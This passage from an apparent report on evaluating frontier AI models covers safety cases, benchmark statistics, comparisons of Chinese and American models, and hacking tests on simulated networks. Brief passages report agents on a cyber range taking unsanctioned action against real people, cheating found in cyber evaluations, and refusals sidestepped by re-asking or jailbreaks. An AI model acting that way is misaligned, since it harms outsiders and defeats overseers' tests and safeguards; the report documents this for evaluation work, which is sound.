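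The simplest argument is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The evidence would be scores below the threshold and proof that the testers tried hard to draw the ability out. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about Astra's hacking ability, so it has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

Clymer and colleagues sketched an argument of that second kind. The developer pays skilled attackers to break the safeguards, estimates the risk from how long they take, and keeps testing after release. It must show that its test requests resemble what criminals would ask for, and that its attackers are at least as capable as the novices in the risk model. It also promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after all the safeguards suddenly failed, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow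 for an attack that needed only a few days or a few answers from the model, and the paper does not resolve that problem.

In a safety case, the developer must explain why a failed attack should count as evidence that the safeguards work, even though it can't prove that they do. The failure would be weak evidence if the attackers were unskilled, badly paid or short of time, or if they owned shares in the company.

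The method has serious weaknesses. Several claims in Clymer and colleagues' example are supported only by "expert assessment". An argument also becomes less likely to hold as it relies on more claims. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 35%. Goemans and colleagues treated their claims as either true or false, but suggested that later work could attach probabilities. In February 2025, Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

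Even a sound argument depends on the developer keeping its promises after release. One reason a safety case could fail, according to Goemans and colleagues, is that there are strong incentives against withdrawing a model from the market.

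## Question sets and benchmark comparisons

Asking a model questions is the cheapest way to find out what it knows. Testers can give every new model the same benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, and have the scores within days.

### How testers build and mark a question set

Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark exactly, but a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right on average. Open questions are closer to what someone would ask in a laboratory but are harder to mark. Specialists write each open question along with a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. A second language model, the judge, compares the answers with the rubric. People then mark a sample of the answers to check how often the judge agrees with them.

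A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be unreliable. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 90% of the time. Errors that favour one side do more damage to a comparison. In an invented example, human experts and a model both answer 40% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts every correct answer. If it also accepts 10% of the experts' wrong answers and 20% of the model's, because the model writes more fluently, the experts score 46% and the model 52%. The UK AI Security Institute uses a group of judges for some of its questions and says that checking their quality is a significant focus of its work.

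### The British results in chemistry and biology

The institute wrote two private sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, with more than 280 open questions in each. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% higher than them in relative terms, or about 61% (38 × 1.6). By the same arithmetic, models in 2022 scored about 23%.

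The models' lead was larger on questions about fixing failed experiments. Biology experts scored 44% on these, and the best models scored about 83%. Models took longer to beat experts when the questions included photographs, but did so in mid-2025.

In a longer type of task, a model writes full instructions for an experiment and two grading models score them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means an essential part is missing. The institute had some of the instructions tested in a laboratory to check the scores. This is a better check than comparing the grading models with human graders, who could make the same mistakes.

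The expert baseline is less demanding than it sounds. A biologist knows one area of the subject well, but the questions cover all of it. The institute also counted some people as experts because of their work in biosecurity policy, and they may not have much laboratory experience. A model that beats the group's average could still know less about any given question than the right specialist.

Another problem is that once every leading model scores above 90%, a benchmark can no longer show how far ahead the best one is. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 91.4% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, each give or take about two points. The two models were far apart on hacking tasks.

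### How sure can testers be of a score?

In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises the report's main distinction, which is between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Testers often report one number without deciding which they mean.

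An invented example shows the difference. A benchmark has 100 questions and a model gets ten tries at each. On half the questions it succeeds 90% of the time, and on the other half 30%, so its benchmark accuracy is 60%. The only uncertainty about that figure comes from luck in the tries. The variance of a single try, p(1 − p), averages 0.15, which gives a standard error of

√(0.15 / (100 × 10)) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

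and a 95% interval of about 58% to 62%. For generalised accuracy, testers must also allow for the luck of which questions ended up in the set. The success rates vary between questions with a variance of 0.09, so the standard error becomes

√((0.09 + 0.15/10) / 100) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

and the interval widens to about 54% to 66%. More tries at the same questions would barely narrow it, while four times as many questions would halve it. A rival model that scored 64% would very probably be better at these 100 questions, but might not be better at the next 100.

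NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. Generalised accuracy is the chance of a correct answer averaged over that curve. For instance, a model with a 73% chance (log-odds of 1) of correctly answering a question of average difficulty would have a generalised accuracy of about 65% if the difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.

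NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. It gave much the same scores as simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. In tests of dangerous knowledge, the hardest assumption to defend is probably that the questions are a fair sample of a larger population, because experts choose them deliberately. The intervals also can't account for questions that nobody thought to write.

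The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but they answered individual questions more consistently on the one that used word problems about simple tables. This consistency matters for misuse because asking again will usually produce the answer if a model fails a random 17% of the time, but not if it always fails the same 17% of questions. Even then, a novice may not recognise the correct answer. NIST also found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models, which makes it harder to set a capability threshold by picking "hard" questions.

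### Rules for running benchmarks

The US center issued a broader draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and preliminary. The center sees automated benchmarks as most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and accepts that they can't meet every aim of an evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform, which an average score can hide.

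The international network of testing bodies followed in July with its own guide to automated tests, NAAIMES (2026). The guide does not cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret the results. A judgement about catastrophic risk depends most on these two steps, so a tester could follow the guide perfectly and still not know whether a score was worrying.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

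The US center has published more benchmark results on Chinese models than on American ones. The gap between Chinese and American models matters for catastrophic risk because the leading Chinese models have had open weights. If an open-weight model matches the best American models of eight months ago, defenders had about eight months between first seeing an ability and facing it in a model that anyone can run without safeguards. The UK institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

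The first assessment, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. When announcing the results, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" but did not estimate how many months DeepSeek was behind.

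The center did that for DeepSeek V4 Pro, in results it published in May 2026. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months, using a method from school testing called item response theory. It is a close relative of NIST's mixed model. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The center fitted this formula to the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, nine of which it listed in its table of results. It gave equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It converted the models' abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten, and plotted them against release dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

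OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The gap was nothing like that even across subjects:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) | 39% |
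| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | Not reported |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 96% |

A single ability score can't describe a model that matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but gets less than half its score in hacking. The "eight months" figure is an average that would change with a different choice of subjects. The mathematics questions are also too easy to show whether there is a gap in that subject.

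On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with American models only about two months old. The center replied that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and that some of them were not public. That is a good answer to a charge of picking favourable tests, but it doesn't show that the five subjects deserve equal weight. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that answers to different questions were related in ways that ordinary scoring ignores. If the same is true of the center's benchmarks, its margin of 28 points either way for DeepSeek V4 Pro is too narrow.

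The center's July assessment of GLM-5.2 named the American models it matched but didn't give a lag in months. Overall, the model performed like GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, and in hacking it performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. This is weak evidence that the overall lag had shrunk from eight months to six, because the center had dropped the abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly, and added a new hacking benchmark. On each of the seven benchmarks outside hacking that both Chinese models took, their scores differed by no more than the margin of error. The evidence for a smaller gap is stronger in hacking, where the AI Security Institute ran its own tests and put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

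Six days before the center finished assessing GLM-5.2, The Next Web (2026) quoted David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, calling the model "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic" and roughly level with GPT-5.5. The center's scores support his claim for science and mathematics but contradict it for hacking and unpublished software tasks. Small choices in the set-up also affect scores. The center used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10%, more than the gap between most of the models.

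GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. None of the 31 public techniques for hijacking an agent worked on it, and it refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that requested working attacks on software and didn't state a bad purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST lists GLM-5.3 among the center's published updates. The center also assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in a joint test with the UK institute, but its estimate of that model's hacking ability had a wide margin of error because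 it came from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

### Why unpublished questions matter

A public benchmark's questions and answers may be in a model's training data. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60% if it had memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions. This can happen without the developer cheating, because training data comes from all over the internet.

NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 to avoid this. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described it as grading models on exclusive data, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that developers' models would not have access to the test data in advance. The programme begins with models that handle images as well as text, so it adds little evidence about catastrophic risk for now.

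The assessments of Chinese models suggest how much unpublished questions could change a result. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the unpublished PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. This could be because the earlier questions had leaked or because PortBench tests a different skill. A fair check for leaks would need new questions of the same kind as the earlier ones.

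Outsiders can't check a private question set for faulty questions, and the set can still leak through use. The center ran the Chinese models on its own servers but accessed the American ones through cloud services, whose operators could in principle have kept the questions.

### What knowledge has to do with danger

A high score on unpublished open questions is strong evidence that a model has the knowledge needed to answer them. It is much weaker evidence that someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, because that person would have to know what to ask, notice wrong answers, obtain materials and do the physical work. The experts who scored 38% on the British biology questions can presumably run an experiment, but a novice may not be able to, even with a more knowledgeable chatbot. The US center's set of sensitive biology questions measures whether a model answers and in how much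 detail, but not whether the answer is right, so it doesn't test knowledge.

A model may also be less able to use what it knows than its scores suggest. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure* (2025) calls high accuracy "at best, a weak proxy for capability", partly because small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. In 2025, the best models scored far above PhD holders on the British question sets but still struggled to complete a biological design task on a computer from beginning to end. They could find the parts but often failed to put them together in the right order.

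Low scores used to be more useful than high ones, because a model that knew less than a biologist was unlikely to help a biologist much. Since 2024, the leading models have scored too high to support that conclusion.

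## Agent tasks and simulated networks

A model that can explain an attack may still be unable to carry it out. A hacker has to try something, read the result and change the plan, often hundreds of times. Agent tests measure whether a model can do this. Testers give it a computer with standard security tools and a goal, and it works alone until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Governments have published more evidence of this kind on hacking than on any other danger.

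### Capture-the-flag tasks

The simplest of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent is supposed to find and exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text, or "flag". Goemans and colleagues chose these tasks as a stand-in for attacks on infrastructure. Answers are much easier to mark than those to open questions about biology, because the agent either submits the right string or doesn't, and it has practically no chance of guessing.

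The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 95 of these tasks and sorts them by the experience a person would need. The lowest level suits a "technical non-expert" such as a data analyst. The next levels are apprentice tasks, practitioner tasks for people with three to ten years in cybersecurity, and expert tasks for those with more than ten. The institute uses 70 of the tasks for comparisons over time, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number at each level. Only eight are expert tasks, the fewest of any level, although expert tasks are the most informative about serious attackers.

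Models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The apprentice and expert figures can't be read as a single trend, because AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) on practitioner and expert tasks, 20 times its limit for the easier levels, and a higher limit raises scores.

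OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks. Digital Today reported that it averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, and solved one puzzle in 10 minutes and 22 seconds that might take a human specialist about 12 hours. The lead is too small to mean much, since the institute's two scores for Mythos differ by more than that. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 99% on practitioner tasks, and that the institute sees hacking ability of this kind as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, other developers will reach the same level without aiming for it, and a developer could limit the ability only by making its models worse at ordinary programming or by adding safeguards.

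### Ranking tasks by how long they take a person

Testers can also rank tasks by the time a human expert needs for them. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds with a given probability. METR developed the method, and the institute applies it to its own hacking tasks. Experts have done over a third of the tasks against the clock, and for the rest the institute relies on expert estimates. The agent then tries every task several times, and the testers fit a curve to its success rates, which usually fall as the tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

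p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls off. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% time horizon of h × 0.25^(1/β). In an invented case with h at two hours and β at 1, the agent would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 30 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks that resemble those in the institute's collection.

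In November 2025, the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, which would multiply them by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which would multiply them by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin. The institute could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of even faster growth.

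Other groups have found similar rates. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study, conducted with ten professional security experts, that found a doubling time of 5.7 months in hacking since 2024. The three estimates use different tasks but much the same method, so they would share any fault in it. For example, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine. The institute says models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

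The estimates for the newest models are the least certain. Only six of the institute's tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few people have been timed on any of the six. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed the limit. Placing the 80% point on the curve requires tasks long enough for the agent to fail. Without the token limit, the best models fail so rarely that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the limit so it can compare models, and accepts that the results understate what they can do.

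### The first simulated networks

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that public capture-the-flag tasks were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with weaknesses placed along a route. The agent starts with access to the network and must work its way to a target, such as protected data. It is supposed to attack only what is inside the simulation, but in July 2026 agents on a range took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

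The range the institute has used most is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and the agent has to progress from exploring it to taking it over completely. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

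Counting steps gives testers an earlier signal than counting finished runs. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, an agent would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish the range 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish it 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap. (In practice some steps are much harder than others, and agents tend to get stuck at the same places.)

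| Reported | Model | Range | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
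| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar success rates. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded from the first results that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. That was a fair reading, because both models could finish the range, but their scores of two and three out of ten don't show which was better. Even the rise from three to six between two versions of Mythos could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten runs about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time.

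Cooling Tower, the second range, simulates a network that includes industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. The newer version was the first model to complete the range. The institute concluded that testing a model once is not enough, because a developer can make it noticeably more capable without releasing it under a new name.

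After the first Mythos result, the institute concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. It would not say whether the model could succeed against a well-defended network. The Last Ones has no defenders or security software, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would be easy to detect.

### Open-weight models and the joint test of Kimi K3

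The institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, based on two comparisons. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on the capture-the-flag tasks, but on the ranges it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The difference between the two kinds of task was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro and was not a leader in hacking even when it was new.

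This could mean open-weight models are better at single skills than at long plans, but the institute treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Testers also can't tell from an agent's progress alone whether it stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for that step or because it lost track of a long task.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. A full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. More attempts make up for low reliability, but they don't help with a step the model can never do. Safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

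In July 2026 the UK institute and the US center jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The center had found Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K3 was much stronger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

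The joint test also included ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks is based on a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and models get credit for each stage they reach on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which is the most serious because it gives an attacker control of the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

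Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, just over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to finish The Last Ones. Measured by average progress on the same range, the lag is about five months, because Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, released in February. The three-month figure matters more to someone defending a weak network against an attacker who can keep trying, while the five-month figure is a better guide to what the model usually does. Neither figure applies to harder targets, as Kimi K3's failure to complete the last stage of ExploitBench suggests.

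TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights. By August, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that had taken over a small simulated company by itself at least once.

### Zero Energy

The institute tried to leave no attack path in its hardest range, Zero Energy, whereas the designers of The Last Ones deliberately included one. It worked on the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves, reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's office, management and research systems are separate, and it has many of the protections that a careful company would use, including automatic security software on its machines.

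The agents started on a computer connected to the network, without any account passwords. Their goal was to gain administrator control over the research systems, and they received no other guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11, not counting any that ended early. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would manage them less than 5% of the time.

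The two models differed more in speed and cost. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Money would therefore not be much of an obstacle to an attacker. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' risk model has less than $30,000, enough for up to 178 median runs with GPT-6.2 Astra.

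The models also worked in a way the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed ideas about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. This is better evidence of skill than a high score on public puzzles, where a model may have read the solution during training.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways:

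- OpenAI's protections against hacking were off, so the result applies to someone who gets past them or steals the model, and not to an ordinary customer.
- The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system watched for an intrusion or responded to one.
- A fault in the set-up of the range's router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face outward.
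- One group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

The router fault is the most awkward of these problems. The institute meant to test whether a model could get into a secure network and then move through it, but the fault let the models skip much of the work of getting in. The results for movement inside the network are still valid, because the internal systems were protected too and nobody had planted a weakness in them. Repeating the test with the router fixed would show how much the fault mattered.

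OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking, and the institute said its results support that rating. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability but weaker evidence of the first, because it is a single simulated network.

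Irregular, a security company that also helped build the UK institute's harder puzzles, tested the same model and reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's tests used a stricter standard for "hardened", which is plausible given the router fault and the missing protections in Zero Energy.

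In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It barely improved on evasion, which covers avoiding detection, scoring 52% compared with the older model's 51%. Evasion matters a great deal when someone is monitoring the network, but nobody was monitoring it in Zero Energy.

### What a solved range says about real networks

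Zero Energy lacks some features that make real networks hard to attack, but it also lacks many that make them easy to attack. It is small, new and tidier than most organisations' networks, with no staff who might fall for a fraudulent email and no forgotten server from ten years ago. It also has no cloud services, which most companies now depend on, and the result doesn't show whether those would be easier or harder for the models to attack.

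The lack of defenders probably matters most. During a 15-hour run, an alert security team could notice the attacker and cut off access well before the end. But many small organisations have nobody on watch at night, and for them a range without defenders is fairly realistic.

The institute noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results, and an attacker could also use these. Risk models need an estimate of how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success, but the test doesn't provide one because the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human hacker. The test does show that the model can do the whole job without help, which may be more worrying than its ability to give advice when the attacker is a novice.

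Recent real attacks look much more like The Last Ones, the easier range, than like Zero Energy, so The Last Ones may be the better guide for predicting harm in the next few months. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked before.

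DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) says that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real ones. The institute plans to study how well AI-led searches for weaknesses perform on real systems, with defenders using the models. This work could show how often real networks contain a path that a model can find. Simulated networks can't show this because their designers decide what goes into them.

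The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day the Zero Energy results came out, without waiting for that evidence. It told organisations that progress in frontier AI had changed the risk calculation for all of them. This was reasonable advice even if the test overstated the danger, since the basic precautions are worth taking anyway.

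### When every model passes

A test can give early warning only while some models fail it. Within months, The Last Ones lost much of its value for comparing the most capable models. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had finished it, and the most reliable did so in six or seven of ten attempts. The institute had predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the most capable models or revealing a trend.

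The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the Astra models beat it the first time they tried. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. Test builders in general face the problem that models improve while a test is being built. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they slightly more than double in the five months it takes to build a range, so models would be able to beat a range designed to be slightly too hard for them by the time it opened.

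The range also gave no gradual warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor succeeded every time. The Last Ones gave more warning, because the number of completed steps rose over several generations of models before any of them finished. A range with no planned route is more realistic, but partial progress on it is harder to score. The institute has built a series of ranges since April, and those of intermediate difficulty could provide some of the missing warning.

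A range that the best models always beat is still useful. Testers can use The Last Ones to track open-weight models as they catch up, as they did with Kimi K3. They can also record time and money instead of success. These measures still clearly separate the two Astra models on Zero Energy, where the newer one needed about 60% less of both. Costs can keep falling long after success rates reach 100%, and they affect how many attackers can afford to try.

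A government can't learn from either use what the next model will be able to do that this one can't. The UK AI Security Institute needs harder tests for that, and it has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. These should be harder to beat, but the results will also be harder to interpret, because a model could fail either because it is weak or because the simulated defenders are unusually good. Scores will be comparable across models only if the defence stays the same. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so successes need checking too.

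## Why an agent's score can mislead

The same agent can get very different scores depending on how much computing power testers allow it, how they treat cheating, whether the agent performs to its full ability, and whether the task works as intended. Some of these factors make an agent look weaker than it is, and others make it look stronger.

### Limits on computing power

Testers have to stop an agent at some point, usually after a fixed number of tokens. If the agent runs out partway through a task, it fails, and the score doesn't show whether it would have succeeded with more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on a week's work, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks only when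 they had 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

The institute scored one recent model at two token budgets. The model's 80% time horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. If a government had set a capability threshold at 80% reliability on two-hour tasks, the model would be far below it at the small budget and well above it at the large one. The more useful result is the one at the budget closer to what an attacker could afford. The institute paid about $85 per 100 million tokens to run Opus models on its ranges. At that rate, the small budget would cost about $2 per task and the large one about $43. Few attackers would find $43 an obstacle, so the four-hour figure is the better guide.

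Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so testing with a small budget also understates progress. For the best models, the larger budget raised the estimated time horizon from about two hours to 14, though the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the longest task takes a person 12 hours. Among models released over the past year, the growth trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the institute's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months shortened accordingly, horizons would double about every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This conversion is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

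The effect is much weaker in some subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that testers usually allow with larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
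| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where increasing the budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The hacking results may therefore not carry over to advice on biology.

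McFadyen and colleagues also let agents submit up to 999 answers per run, and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the later answers added 25 points when the agent learned whether each one was correct, but only 9 when it didn't. This feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. Someone who asks for help with an experiment may not know which of several answers to trust, so the higher score would overstate how much the model helps them.

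To check whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast the score was still rising at the limit. If y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, the rate is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

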